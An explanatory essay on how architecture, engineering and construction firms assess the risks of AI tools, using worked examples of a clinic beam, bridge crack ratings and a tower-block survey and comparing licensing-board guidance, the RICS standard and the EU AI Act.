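# Assessing the risks of AI tools before they are used in architecture, engineering and construction

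## AI tools in building projects and what an assessment before use has to decide

Architects, engineers and contractors use artificial intelligence (AI) tools to read drawings, look up building codes, prepare calculations, rate cracks in concrete and decide which crew works where. A risk assessment is a written examination of such a tool, completed before its output can influence a project. It sets out what the tool will do, how it can fail, what a failure would lead to and who would catch it. It ends with a decision on whether the firm may use the tool and on what terms.

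The industry makes many mistakes without AI. The Get It Right Initiative (GIRI), a British not-for-profit that works on construction error, estimates that avoidable errors cost the UK £10–25 billion a year. GIRI's *Artificial Intelligence and Error Reduction* (2025) treats AI both as a way to reduce that cost and as a new source of error. It advises firms to consider, before giving a task to AI, how critical the task is, what an error would lead to, and how mature the model is for that application. This advice is sensible, but a firm can follow it only once it knows where in the job the tool will be used.

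### One beam, from calculation to inspection

Suppose an architect widens the entrance of a clinic, and the concrete beam above it must now span nine metres instead of eight.

An engineer first recalculates the beam, usually by building a finite element model, which divides the structure into small pieces so that a computer can solve for the forces and movements in each. The engineer enters the coordinates of every joint, connects the members and assigns supports, materials and loads. *Agentic Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis of 3D Frame Systems* (2026) describes this routine as slow and prone to error. Language models can now do much of it. The system in *Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models* (2026) turns a written description into input files for three analysis programs, and the engineer then inspects the result.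 Mistakes at this stage are easy to miss because the analysis program may work perfectly and return precise results for the wrong beam. *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (2026) gives the example of a language model that confuses a beam's span with its total length.

Designers next have to update the drawings to show the new span. A set can run to hundreds of sheets, and the beam appears on several of them, including the floor plan, a section and the schedule that lists every reinforcing bar. *CivilCADBench* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how designers derive a new sheet from an existing one when a member changes size. In one example, a slab widens from 325 to 350 centimetres, so bar counts, bar lengths and schedule rows must change while everything else stays the same. The best of the seven AI models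 tested scored above 90 per cent on reading drawings and 48 per cent on this kind of redesign. The paper also describes an error that doesn't show in print. A drawing file sorts its lines into named layers, such as reinforcement or structural outline, and printing discards the layers. A file with lines on the wrong layer can therefore print correctly and still mislead the next person who edits it.

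A colleague or outside reviewer checks the calculation against the drawing, and both against the building code. In Informed Infrastructure's *AI in Engineering*, J. Nick Otto of the US engineering firm Kimley-Horn expects AI to speed up such reviews and flag potential conflicts. Researchers have also built language-model systems that check code compliance in building information models, digital models that hold data on each component of a building. *Training-Free Agentic Computer Vision for Structural Component Detection* (2026) lists this among the field's current uses.

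Someone then has to approve the design. In the United States, a licensed engineer stamps the drawings and takes responsible charge, a licensing doctrine that requires the engineer to control the work and be able to answer for its decisions. For the clinic, the engineer must be able to explain why the bars at mid-span became thicker, even if software proposed the change. The Construction Index's *Building confidence in AI* likewise states that "the computer told us to do it" will be no defence in court.

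The contractor builds from the prints. On site, AI agents log activity, flag safety issues and summarise long documents, according to Business Report's *How the building boom is fueling a new wave of AI tools*. GIRI describes one assistant, TrunkText, that lets site teams ask about specifications and change orders in ordinary language. If such an assistant answered from the superseded drawing, the crew would cut steel for the outdated eight-metre beam.

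Someone must inspect the reinforcing steel before the pour, because the concrete will hide it. GIRI offers a hypothetical case in which an AI planner clears a pour because of a mislabelled status update. A person reviewing the planner's reasoning notices that nobody has signed off the reinforcement inspection, and the pour is delayed. Image models also compare finished work with the design and may rate cracks in a beam years later. Errors become harder to correct as a project progresses. An engineer can correct a wrong span in a calculation in minutes, but correcting it after the pour may require a demolition crew.

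### Four kinds of tool

Conventional engineering software follows rules that its makers can write down. A beam program given the same span, load and section returns the same bending moment every time, and an engineer can check the result by hand. For a uniform load *w* on a simply supported span *L*, the greatest moment is *wL*²/8, so lengthening the clinic's span from 8 to 9 metres raises it by about 27 per cent. Such programs do contain bugs, but a tester who finds one can reproduce it. According to a December 2024 article by the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE), engineers who took the calculations of traditional software at face value must now expect fallible output from AI.

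Language models that answer from documents are the most familiar of the new tools. Samsami, in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Construction Projects*, describes a large language model as a statistical function, fitted to a very large body of text, that returns the most probable continuation of its input. The model does not look anything up, so when asked for the minimum concrete cover over reinforcement in a car park, it may give a clause number and a figure in millimetres that are not based on any code, and a wrong answer looks just like a right one. Suppliers reduce this problem through retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software finds the relevant pages of the code and passes them to the model with the question. Samsami calls this an imperfect control because legal research tools built on it still invented answers.

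An agent is a language model given a task, files or systems it may consult and actions it may take, with the result of one action informing the next. It might open the clinic's drawing file, lengthen the beam, update the bar schedule and save a new revision. An agent may succeed at a request once and fail at the same request the next time. In *StructureClaw*, Qin, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models 50 standard structural-analysis requests, three times each. Single runs succeeded 82.9 per cent of the time, but all three runs succeeded for only 67.3 per cent of the pairings of request and model. One successful demonstration is therefore weak evidence that an agent will handle even the same request correctly again, whereas it would show that a beam program can be relied on for at least that case.

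Samsami considers an agent's read and write permissions the important facts about it, because its write permissions determine what its errors can affect. If an agent drafts a memo about the beam, the memo's reader still makes the decision, but an agent that can write to the project's document system may send the wrong beam to site. Using several agents together adds another weakness at the hand-off, where one agent treats another's mistake as fact and no single person is in a position to notice.

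Vision models sort images into categories that they learned from labelled examples. Robok's SiteLens checks footage from a site's existing cameras for missing protective equipment, and Buildots compares images from helmet-mounted cameras with the design model to track progress. A vision model will usually give the same label to the same file, so it can be mistaken for conventional software. But its rule consists of a great many fitted numbers, which no engineer can work through by hand the way they can *wL*²/8. It may also rate the same crack differently in a second photograph taken in the rain.

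Prediction models estimate cost, time or risk from the records of past projects. nPlan, a company that forecasts how long construction activities will take, claims an archive of more than 750,000 project schedules, according to ITPro's *How tech is changing the construction industry*. A forecast is harder to mark right or wrong than a bending moment. If a model gives the clinic's frame a 70 per cent chance of finishing by June and the frame finishes in July, the forecast may still have been good. A firm can test calibration, which is how closely the probabilities a tool gives match how often the predicted outcomes occur. Of 100 activities given a 70 per cent chance of finishing on time, about 70 should do so.

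Products often combine these kinds. Samsami works through a hypothetical bridge repair for which a contractor buys one platform with five agents. They review specifications, rate the condition of the structure, allocate crews and score subcontractors, watch for missing safety equipment, and forecast schedule and cost. Approving the platform as a whole would mean very little, so an assessment should treat each function separately. A function is one task that a tool performs for one purpose. Rating the bridge's condition and allocating crews are different functions, and good results in one are no evidence about the other.

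### How many firms use them

Surveys disagree widely on how common these tools are, mainly because their questions differ. *Dampened Expectations* reports a survey that the Associated General Contractors of America (AGC), a trade body, ran with the software company Sage between 4 November and 15 December 2025. It drew 951 responses, and 61 per cent said that their firms use AI or plan to increase investment in it, up from 44 per cent a year earlier. That figure counts firms that plan to invest more but do not yet use any AI tool. The breakdown by task is more informative, with 45 per cent using AI for office and administrative work, 23 per cent for estimating and 20 per cent for design or preconstruction.

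In the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) *Artificial intelligence in construction report*, Sawhney and Pitman (2025) asked instead how far organisations had adopted AI on their construction projects. The RICS survey, held in the first quarter of 2025, drew more than 2,200 responses worldwide, 48 per cent of them from the UK. About 45 per cent of respondents reported no use and 34 per cent were running early pilots. Just under 12 per cent used AI regularly in specific processes, and 7 per cent did not know.

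*AI in commercial property and construction report 2026* (Storey, Sawhney and Pitman, 2026) drew on 1,883 construction responses from the first quarter of 2026, and the group with no AI use was more than a third smaller than in those earlier figures. Around two-thirds reported some use, but most of it was in pilots. 39 per cent were piloting AI, 19 per cent used it regularly and about 4 per cent had widespread or full integration. No such figure should be read alone, as results from the software company Bluebeam show. In its October 2024 report, 48 per cent of firms used AI in design, but in the Bluebeam survey that ASCE (2025) covered in December 2025, only 27 per cent used AI at all. The gap is probably due to a change in the questions or the respondents, since use is unlikely to have fallen that far in a year.

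Storey and colleagues also suggest why a firm might not know which AI tools it has. The large software platforms have added AI features to subscriptions that firms already hold, so a firm can acquire a tool without anyone deciding to buy it. An assessment that begins only when somebody raises a purchase order will miss those features. The firm therefore has to start by listing the AI features its staff already have.

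### Likelihood, consequence and the terms of an assessment

Risk combines the likelihood of an error with its consequence. If a tool misreads one door schedule in 50 and each mistake costs £300 to put right, the expected loss is £6 per schedule. If it misreads one beam span in 5,000 and each mistake costs £2 million to repair, the expected loss is £400 per span, although the mistake is a hundred times rarer. These figures do not include injuries. The decision about the beam is a consequential decision, meaning one where an error could harm people, breach a code or contract, or cost a substantial sum to put right.

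Suppose a county wants AI to rate cracks in its concrete bridge decks from photographs. The assessment begins with the decision scope, which is a written statement of which decisions an AI function may influence, on which projects, and what it may read and change. This function may read inspection photographs of concrete decks and enter a proposed rating in a draft field, but it may not change the final inspection record or the bridge's load limit.

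The county then lists the failure modes, which are the ways the tool can fail to perform its function. It might mistake a shadow for a crack, or miss a crack under a salt stain. Some failures will have a common cause. If the supplier trained the model on dry decks in sunshine and the county's decks are wet for half the year, the ratings may be repeatedly wrong in the same direction. This is data bias, a systematic error caused by data that do not represent the cases the tool will be used on.

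An intervention threshold, also called an override threshold, is a condition, set before the tool is put into use, under which a person must review an output before anyone acts on it. The county might send its inspector every rating of "severe" and every rating with a stated confidence below 90 per cent, though a confidence limit helps only if the tool is well calibrated. An override is a person's decision to reject or change the tool's output, as when the inspector changes "minor" to "severe". The county also needs a stop rule, which sets in advance when it will withdraw the tool until someone has reassessed it. It might withdraw the tool after more than five overrides per 100 ratings in a month, or after the tool rates a single severe crack as minor.

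All of this assumes that the inspector checks the tool's ratings. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without checking it independently, and after 200 sound ratings an inspector may accept the next without opening the photograph. A more accurate tool may not help. In a March 2026 article from ASCE, Dan Reynolds of the engineering firm Walter P Moore argued that a model correct 98 per cent of the time would make the other 2 per cent harder to find.

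The results go into a risk register, an up-to-date record of each risk and its likelihood, impact, owner and treatment. The county might list the risk of missing cracks under salt stains, with a high impact and a likelihood that is unknown before a trial. The bridge inspection manager would own the risk, and the treatment would be for an inspector to review every stained deck. Contractors have long kept such registers for risks like bad ground and late steel deliveries. RICS has required them for its members' use of AI since March 2026, as Samsami notes, but the RICS standard does not specify what they should contain.

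### Approve, approve with limits, or refuse

An assessment can reach one of three decisions about a function within a stated scope. A firm can approve the function outright when errors would do little harm and someone would notice them during normal work. Drafting the minutes of a weekly site meeting may qualify if the people who attended correct the draft.

Approval with limits suits a function that is useful but can do damage outside known conditions. The county could allow crack ratings on concrete decks as drafts only, with the inspector's thresholds and the stop rule in force from the first day. The limits must be specific enough for someone to notice a breach. "Use with human oversight" is too vague because it doesn't specify which outputs a person must see or how much time they have to review them.

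A firm should refuse a use of an AI tool when an error would have serious consequences and the firm can neither estimate how likely errors are nor reliably catch them before they cause harm. The county should therefore refuse a function that automatically raises a bridge's load limit based on photographs, even if the supplier sells it alongside the crack ratings. The refusal need not be permanent, since a trial on the county's own bridges could supply the missing evidence. An approval in one setting also does not automatically apply in another. A tunnel operator would have good reason to refuse the crack-rating function that the county accepts if its tunnels have wet brick linings, on which nobody has tested the model.

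## Relying on the engineer who signs, or on a written assessment by the firm

A county that approves an AI crack-rating function, or a tunnel operator that refuses it, needs reasons for its decision. Engineering bodies in the United States and Europe mostly rely on the professional who signs the work. That person must understand and verify it, whatever software helped produce it. RICS, the surveyors' professional body, also requires firms to assess a tool in writing before their surveyors depend on it. A firm can use both approaches, but they sometimes lead to different conclusions about the same tool.

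### AI as one more tool

Engineers already depend on help that can be wrong. A junior colleague may mix up two load cases, or a spreadsheet may refer to the wrong cell, and the engineer who stamps the drawing has to find the mistake or answer for it. People who see AI as one more tool see no need for a separate system of approval, because the engineer has the same duty to check a calculation wherever it came from.

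ASCE's *Policy Statement 573* (2024) states that civil engineers must keep responsibility for planning, designing, building, operating and maintaining projects, because AI cannot replace a licensed engineer's judgement or be held accountable. The point about accountability would still apply if the tools became very accurate. A licensing board can suspend an engineer and a client can sue one, but neither can do anything comparable to a language model.

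After many inquiries from engineers, the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors concluded that it needed no new rule for AI. Its *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) permits AI on the same terms as other software. Licensees must check that the output is complete, accurate and consistent with accepted engineering principles, and they should not use AI for work in which they lack competence. The National Council of Structural Engineers Associations (NCSEA) takes the same position in answers it updated in July 2025. It says engineers must validate every output, whether it comes from AI, an intern or a conventional program, and it compares an error by AI to one by a junior engineer. It also expects lawsuits over unsafe designs that involved AI.

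Hoke (2025), ASCE's general counsel, supports this position with an example from medicine. In 2015, IBM launched Watson for Oncology, an AI system that advised on cancer treatment. Its trainers found real patient records messy and turned increasingly to hypothetical cases, so the system largely reflected the recommendations of a few doctors at one American hospital. In one test, an imaginary patient had a history of severe bleeding, and the system recommended a drug that can cause severe bleeding. Hoke nevertheless knows of no reports that the system harmed anyone, and credits the doctors who weighed its advice against their own judgement.

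The case only partly supports that conclusion. An absence of reports does not show how many bad recommendations the doctors received or how many they rejected. Hoke also notes that the system was mainly useful for confirming treatments that a doctor had already chosen. A doctor who has already reached a decision is in a good position to spot a bad suggestion. An engineer who asks an agent to redesign a beam without first estimating the answer has much less to check the result against.

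### What control of the work involves

An engineer in responsible charge must direct the work as well as review the final drawings. The *Model Law* (2023), a template for state licensing boards from the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), defines responsible charge as "direct control and personal supervision" of the work. States add detail. The Oregon Administrative Rules' *Responsible Charge* lists the acts that show it, which include reviewing designs, establishing the method, setting the quality controls, communicating with clients and correcting errors. *Responsible Charge*, a position statement from the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), says the engineer should take an active part from conception to completion.

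Suppose an agent redesigns the clinic's beam overnight and chooses thicker bars, and the engineer first sees the new drawings in the morning. The engineer can review them, but the agent chose the method and made the engineering decision. The engineer would have a better claim to responsible charge if they had told the agent which sheets it could change, fixed the loads and the design method, and required a list of every altered bar. Before the tool runs, the engineer therefore has to exercise much of the control that these definitions describe.

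NCEES adopted a position statement on AI at its annual meeting in August 2025 (NCEES, *Licensure Exchange*, 2025). The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors circulated the text to its licensees in January 2026 in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), noting that it was not part of state law. The statement requires engineers to make independent checks before they act on AI output. It also calls for clear documentation of the methods, data sources and assumptions behind the results, and for state boards to write their own rules.

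North Carolina's licensing board had already issued stricter guidelines. Under its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), an engineer must oversee all the data that go into an AI tool and be able to reproduce the output without any AI program. The board also expects records of inputs, outputs, assessments of the tool and the steps taken to validate it.

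This requirement is reasonable for the clinic's beam, because an engineer can calculate the bending moment by hand and size the bars with conventional software. But nobody could reproduce a schedule forecast based on hundreds of thousands of past projects without some kind of AI program, so a literal reading would keep such forecasts out of engineering services in the state. For crack ratings, the requirement is weaker than it looks, because an experienced inspector who is capable of rating all 10,000 photographs of a county's decks could meet it without rating any. The guidelines tell licensees to review and validate outputs regularly, but don't specify how many.

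### A qualified person at the bridge

The US bridge inspection rule is more specific about what the professional must do. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 650.313 Inspection procedures* requires a qualified team leader to be at the bridge and actively participate throughout each initial, routine, in-depth or underwater inspection. Inspectors may use advanced technologies from a federal reference manual as equipment when these offer the only practical way to reach or assess part of a bridge, but the team leader must still be there.

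To lead a bridge inspection team, licensed professional engineers now also need six months of bridge inspection experience, according to Aspire's *National Bridge Inspection Standards*. The Federal Highway Administration's *Questions and Answers on the National Bridge Inspection Standards* (2023) explains that each state must keep a registry of its certified inspectors, with their qualifications and any adverse actions against them. A state may delegate inspections to a county but stays responsible for them. Someone other than an inspection report's author must carry out its quality review.

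The county in the earlier example could therefore let software propose crack ratings while a team leader inspects the deck, but it could not replace the visit with photographs. Other safety measures depend on these ratings. A change in a bridge's condition can require a new calculation of the load it can carry, and if the limit must be lowered, the owner has at most 30 days to post the new one. If software rates a severe crack as minor and nobody corrects the rating, the load will not be recalculated and no lower limit will be posted.

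The rule sets training and experience requirements for team leaders, but its inspection procedures include no test for software that proposes a condition rating. It also cannot ensure that a team leader avoids automation bias when inspecting the deck with the software's rating already on a tablet.

### Three tiers of control

Fully verifying every AI output would waste time on minor ones, such as an email about parking. *Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI*, by Cortis, Edman and colleagues, recommends that engineers match the control to the possible harm. The note comes from a working group of Engineers Europe, a federation of national engineering bodies. It again starts from the principle that engineers are personally responsible for approving work and cannot delegate that responsibility to a tool. It then divides uses of AI into three tiers.

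| Risk | Uses of AI | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Formatting text, improving clarity, summarising non-critical information | Basic review for accuracy and appropriateness |
| Medium | Drafting technical summaries, supporting preliminary analysis, organising project information | Review by a competent engineer, with cross-checks against known data, calculations or standards |
| High | Anything that influences design decisions, safety-critical elements, regulatory compliance or formal sign-off | Formal verification and validation, traceability to source data and assumptions, independent review |

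Verification in the top tier means checking that a result is correct, while validation means confirming that it suits its purpose. For the clinic's beam, an engineer could verify that the program calculated *wL*²/8 correctly for a nine-metre span. Validation would include checking whether the formula applies, because it assumes a beam that rests freely on its supports. A concrete beam cast together with its columns also bends at the ends and needs reinforcement there, which the formula doesn't account for even when it is calculated correctly.

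The tiers are useful because they depend on consequences, which a firm can often judge before it knows how accurate a tool is. They are harder to apply when someone later uses an output for a different purpose. Suppose AI summarises a ground investigation for a project meeting, which is a medium-risk task. A month later, a designer uses the soil strength from the summary to size a foundation, but nobody has given the summary the independent review that the top tier requires for this use. A firm could avoid this by stating in the decision scope that designers must take soil values from the original report.

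### How much checking is enough

None of these bodies specifies how much checking fulfils the engineer's duty. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors circulated a requirement for "independent checks", but an engineer who recalculates one number has made an independent check. For the clinic, the engineer might recalculate the bending moment at the new nine-metre span, confirm that the new bars can resist it, and sign. However, the deflection of a uniformly loaded, simply supported beam grows with the fourth power of its span, so with the same load per metre and the same stiffness, the beam sags about 60 per cent more. It may be strong enough but bend too much for the glass doors beneath it.

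An experienced structural engineer would routinely check deflection because engineers have a good idea of where beam calculations go wrong. They know much less about where an agent will go wrong in a set of 200 drawings. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors treats AI like other software, while NCSEA also compares AI errors with those of interns, and these comparisons suggest different checks. An engineer can test a conventional program on problems with known answers and then concentrate on the inputs. With an intern, the engineer reads the work, asks why the bars changed and learns over several months which mistakes to expect. Test problems reveal less about an agent, whose results vary between runs. An agent can explain its choice of bars, but the explanation may not describe how it chose them.

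Time pressure makes the gap more serious. If AI cuts a redesign from six hours to one and a thorough check takes four, the firm saves one hour, but it would save four and a half if the engineer checked for only half an hour. In both cases the engineer has reviewed the work, and a manager who looks only at hours would prefer the shorter review.

Some people who hold this view have begun to look beyond the final output. An engineer who checks the arithmetic in a finished calculation still cannot tell whether the firm chose the right tool. In NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026), Chantell Cornett, a public member of Arizona's licensing board, proposes that investigators consider whether AI was the right tool, whether the licensee used it the right way and under proper oversight, and whether the licensee accepted full responsibility. She suggests that firms start by using AI for scheduling, correspondence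 and other administrative work. NSPE would hold people to the same standards as licensed engineers if they design or deploy AI systems that directly affect public safety. NCSEA has published a sample AI policy for structural engineering firms.

### What RICS requires from the firm

A surveying firm might want AI to go through drone photographs of a tower block and mark where surveyors should look for cracked render or loose panels. A surveyor can check every marked spot and still not know what the tool missed. The surveyor also can't tell from the marked photographs whether the supplier keeps the images, or whether its contract leaves the firm to pay for a missed defect. If the firm has uploaded confidential drawings without permission, reviewing the output carefully won't undo the disclosure.

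Pullinger and Rowlands (2025), in *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice*, set out the RICS standard, which has applied to members and regulated firms worldwide since 9 March 2026. They start with the firm because it will usually use a tool repeatedly for the same type of service, so it can deal with many of the risks up front. They also want to prevent staff from using AI unintentionally or becoming complacent about it. In the United States, ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026) similarly treats AI as an organisational risk that engineering firms have to identify and govern. But the RICS requirements are mandatory. RICS takes compliance into account in disciplinary proceedings and expects courts to do the same, although legislation such as the EU's AI Act takes precedence where it conflicts with the standard.

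A firm first decides whether the tool's output will have a material impact on its service, which depends on whether and how the output can influence the service. According to Pullinger and Rowlands, material outputs include summaries that a surveyor relies on in a report, significant parts of an opinion, and recommendations about which part of a building to investigate for a fault. The tower-block tool's output clearly has a material impact, and the firm must record that decision with its reasons. The standard does not require a record when a firm decides that the impact is not material, although that decision frees it from most of the later steps. If something goes wrong, an investigator may then be unable to tell whether the firm misjudged the impact or never considered it.

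The firm must then assess in writing whether AI is the most appropriate tool for the task. It has to consider the service, the nature of the task, the alternatives, the available information on environmental and stakeholder impacts, the risks to data, and the risk and consequences of errors and bias. For the tower block, the alternatives might include rope access or a surveyor who looks through the same photographs without AI. This test is harder to meet than showing that the tool works, because a good AI function may still be a worse choice than two days of rope access on a small building. A firm may write one standing policy for a type of service instead of a new assessment for every job. That saves paperwork, but a policy written with rendered concrete in mind could end up covering a timber-clad building.

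Before buying a system, the firm must put written questions to the supplier. The minimum list covers:

- the system's environmental impact and the stakeholders who took part in its development
- compliance with data and confidentiality laws, and permission to use data about individuals
- the accuracy, relevance and diversity of the training data, including known gaps and risks of bias
- the type and extent of the supplier's liability

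If the supplier gives little or no information, the firm must record the resulting risks but may still go ahead. It must also record how far anyone has tested whether the system is fit for purpose. These duties apply before procurement, so they fit poorly with an AI feature that arrives in an update to software the firm already has. The written comparison suits such features better because it applies before use.

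The firm also keeps a register of the AI systems that materially affect its services. Each entry gives the system, its purpose, the date of first use and the date when the firm will next review whether the system is appropriate. Because the entry includes a purpose, a firm that bought the tool to find loose panels should notice when somebody proposes using it to estimate repair costs.

The firm must keep a separate risk register, and the standard prescribes its headings and some of its contents. The register must cover bias, erroneous outputs, missing information about the system or its training data, and the supplier's retention or use of the firm's data. For each risk, it gives a description, the likelihood and impact, a management plan, and a colour or similar rating. It also states the firm's risk appetite, which is the level of risk it will accept in pursuit of its objectives, and tracks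 progress. The staff who make decisions about AI must review the register at least quarterly. This is an advantage over relying on whoever signs each job, because the reviewers can notice that the same defect was missed in six buildings, each inspected by a different surveyor.

Before using the tool, the firm must tell clients in writing when and why it will do so. The terms of engagement must explain how clients can contest the tool's use or seek redress, and whether they can opt out.

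### The named surveyor and the random sample

Once the tool starts to produce results, the firm must make a written decision about the reliability of any output with a material impact. The decision lists the relevant assumptions, the main concerns with the reason for each, and anything that could reduce those concerns. It ends with a conclusion on whether the firm can reasonably use the output for its intended purpose. A qualified, named surveyor prepares or supervises the decision and accepts responsibility for the output's use. If the surveyor concludes that the output is unusable, the client must receive that conclusion and the reasoning in writing.

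For the tower block, the surveyor might note that the drone photographed the north wall in poor light and that the supplier disclosed little about its training images. A second flight could retake the photographs in better light. The surveyor could use the marked locations to decide where to look first, without assuming that unmarked walls are sound. A written record of this reasoning is much more useful than a signature under "AI output reviewed", because a colleague can see which concern remained and disagree with the conclusion.

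A written decision for each of 10,000 photographs would take longer than the inspection. Pullinger and Rowlands therefore generally do not require one when a firm automates outputs or produces them in large numbers. The firm must instead examine random samples at regular intervals, and it remains accountable for every output. The standard does not specify how large the samples should be, how often to take them, or how many errors should lead the firm to stop.

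This exception depends on the number of outputs, whereas the tiers in Cortis and colleagues depend on what an output may affect. The difference matters for the tower block because the tool produces thousands of results, any of which may concern a panel above a pavement. Under the RICS standard, the firm could check a random sample. Under the European note, an engineer would treat the results as high-risk and arrange formal verification and independent review. A careful firm could combine the two approaches by sampling the ordinary results and sending a surveyor to every wall above a public entrance, even where the tool found nothing.

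### Structural engineers and the ISO standards

The Institution of Structural Engineers' *Implementing AI in structural engineering* also starts with the organisation. Under the guidance, a firm writes an AI policy that includes risk assessments, shares it with clients and other stakeholders, and reviews it at planned intervals, perhaps quarterly or annually. The firm also names the people responsible and trains staff to understand how the tools produce their results. However, the guidance calls for firms to prepare statements in three situations, all of which involve developing AI tools, whereas RICS expects most of its members to buy theirs from suppliers.

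Some of the institution's advice would strengthen the RICS process. The institution recommends that firms give staff a way to report concerns, possibly anonymously, and have a mechanism to shut down unsafe tools. When an error is found, the firm should also trace other projects that may contain it. If the tower-block tool turned out to miss loose panels in shadow, the firm would have to stop using it and return to the buildings where the firm had relied on its results. The RICS standard requires a date for the next review but no equivalent procedure for stopping the use of a tool between reviews. The institution also recommends a plan for retiring tools. Its example is software based on the first generation of the Eurocodes, the European structural design codes, which may have to be retired when the second generation takes effect.

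The institution suggests review by a senior engineer to catch any errors AI makes in structural elements. This again raises the question of what the senior engineer must check. The guidance also suggests keeping these tools from the most junior engineers until they have shown that they understand the process. That could protect the supply of competent reviewers, since an engineer who has never designed a beam by hand will struggle to recognise a badly designed one.

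The institution aims to align its advice with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, and suggests that larger organisations may want certification. Such a system includes the policies, responsibilities and audits through which an organisation governs its use of AI. Two related standards give narrower guidance, ISO/IEC 23894 on managing AI risks and ISO/IEC 42005 on assessing how an AI system may affect individuals and society. All three concern the organisation's process. A supplier with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has satisfied an auditor about how it manages AI, but a county cannot learn from the certificate how many cracks the supplier's model misses on wet concrete.

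### A risk register without an error limit

The RICS standard is more detailed but has the same limitation. It requires a firm to state the likelihood of an error and its appetite for risk, but the firm can give the likelihood as a word such as "possible". The glossary in Pullinger and Rowlands lists five general categories of appetite: averse, minimalist, cautious, open and ambitious. Suppose two firms each use AI on photographs that contain 2,000 real defects over a year. One firm's tool misses 1 defect in 20 and the other's misses 1 in 500, so the firms overlook 100 and 4 defects respectively. Both could enter "missed defects: possible, high impact, cautious appetite, amber" in their registers and review the entry every quarter.

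The supplier questions do not close this gap, because the minimum list covers the accuracy of the training data but not how often the finished system is wrong. A firm must record the extent of practical testing, but it could truthfully record that there was none. RICS has good reasons for not setting a maximum error rate. The standard covers valuation, construction and land surveying in every country, and RICS could hardly set a limit for each tool. An error rate that is harmless in a tool for sorting site photographs could be intolerable in one that looks for loose cladding.

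The firm can set an error limit for its own function. For example, it could decide not to rely on the tower-block tool if it misses more than 1 loose panel in 200, and enter that figure in the risk register in place of "cautious". It would then need to test the tool on buildings where surveyors had already found the loose panels by hand, with enough loose panels to distinguish a tool that misses 1 in 200 from one that misses 1 in 20.

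## Relying on legal duties, or on measured performance

A surveying firm can decide to reject any tool that misses more than 1 loose panel in 200, but it may struggle to apply that limit. The supplier may not say how often the tool is wrong, and the firm may have found too few loose panels to test it. People who favour enforceable law would require suppliers to disclose more about tools for certain purposes, while those who favour measured performance would withhold approval until somebody has counted the tool's errors and worked out how many outputs the firm's staff can review.

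### Why the law starts with a tool's purpose

A supplier knows which photographs trained its model, but a firm that buys one subscription has little power to make it share them. A law can require the supplier to keep documentation, and can let an authority demand that documentation and fine suppliers that don't comply. It can also protect people who have no contract with the firm, such as a labourer whom software ranks as unreliable without an engineer stamping the ranking.

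The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans a few uses of AI, attaches extensive duties to a list of high-risk uses and regulates the rest much less. Most of the high-risk duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has fewer.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) use a system's intended purpose, as defined by its provider, to determine whether it belongs on the high-risk list. Adding a human reviewer does not in itself take a system off the list. Under the Act, human oversight is one of the duties that apply to high-risk systems. For the engineering bodies, by contrast, competent review makes AI output acceptable. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the law firm ADVANT Nctm describes them as the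 main reference currently available for classifying systems.

High-risk systems remain legal, but their providers must meet requirements for training data, technical documentation, human oversight and accuracy. Article 15 also requires them to declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use, which is close to the information the surveying firm could not get. Whether construction firms benefit depends on which of their tools are on the list.

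### Bridges and the infrastructure list

The list is in Annex III of the Act, and the Commission can change it only through a formal procedure. Point 2 covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Samsami notes that point 2 does not mention buildings, bridges or tunnels, and that management and operation do not include design or inspection. On this reading, point 2 covers neither the agent that redesigns the clinic's beam nor the function that rates cracks in a bridge. Samsami calls this counterintuitive, because a civil engineer would consider condition ratings the most safety-critical function of the platform in the bridge repair example.

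The draft guidelines make this conclusion less certain for bridges. Their examples of safety functions include detecting worn parts of critical infrastructure that may need replacement. They also class a system that recognises heavy objects on vulnerable bridges as high-risk. However, they exclude predictive maintenance that is only one of several precautions. A crack-rating function that supplements regular inspections resembles the excluded case. But if its supplier sells it as a way to decide whether a deck needs inspecting at all, it looks more like detecting worn parts.

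Even then, under the guidelines, point 2 would apply only when the user is an organisation that an EU member state has identified as critical under separate legislation. The same function could therefore be high-risk for a national road authority but unlisted for a small town whose bridge has the same cracks. The supplier may not know whether a customer has been identified as critical, because critical organisations need not reveal their status. Such an organisation can still write the high-risk requirements into its purchase contract without giving the reason.

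The European Union's July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), left Annex III unchanged but clarified what counts as a safety component. A component has a safety function if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Software used solely for convenience, optimisation or quality control unrelated to safety does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety, as missing a crack in a bridge could. But the amendment does not add bridge inspection to the list, so it does not settle whether inspection software is covered.

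### Software that allocates and monitors workers

Point 4(b) of Annex III applies much more widely on site. It covers AI that makes decisions about the terms of a working relationship, allocates tasks according to individual behaviour or personal traits, or monitors and evaluates people's performance and behaviour. This includes a function that assigns crews based on who arrived late last month, but it is easier to argue that a function that only matches crane licences to free shifts falls outside point 4(b).

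Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a listed system that poses no significant risk. The system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already completed, look for departures from past decision patterns, or prepare for a later assessment. The provider makes this judgement itself, but must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database, where a contractor can look it up.

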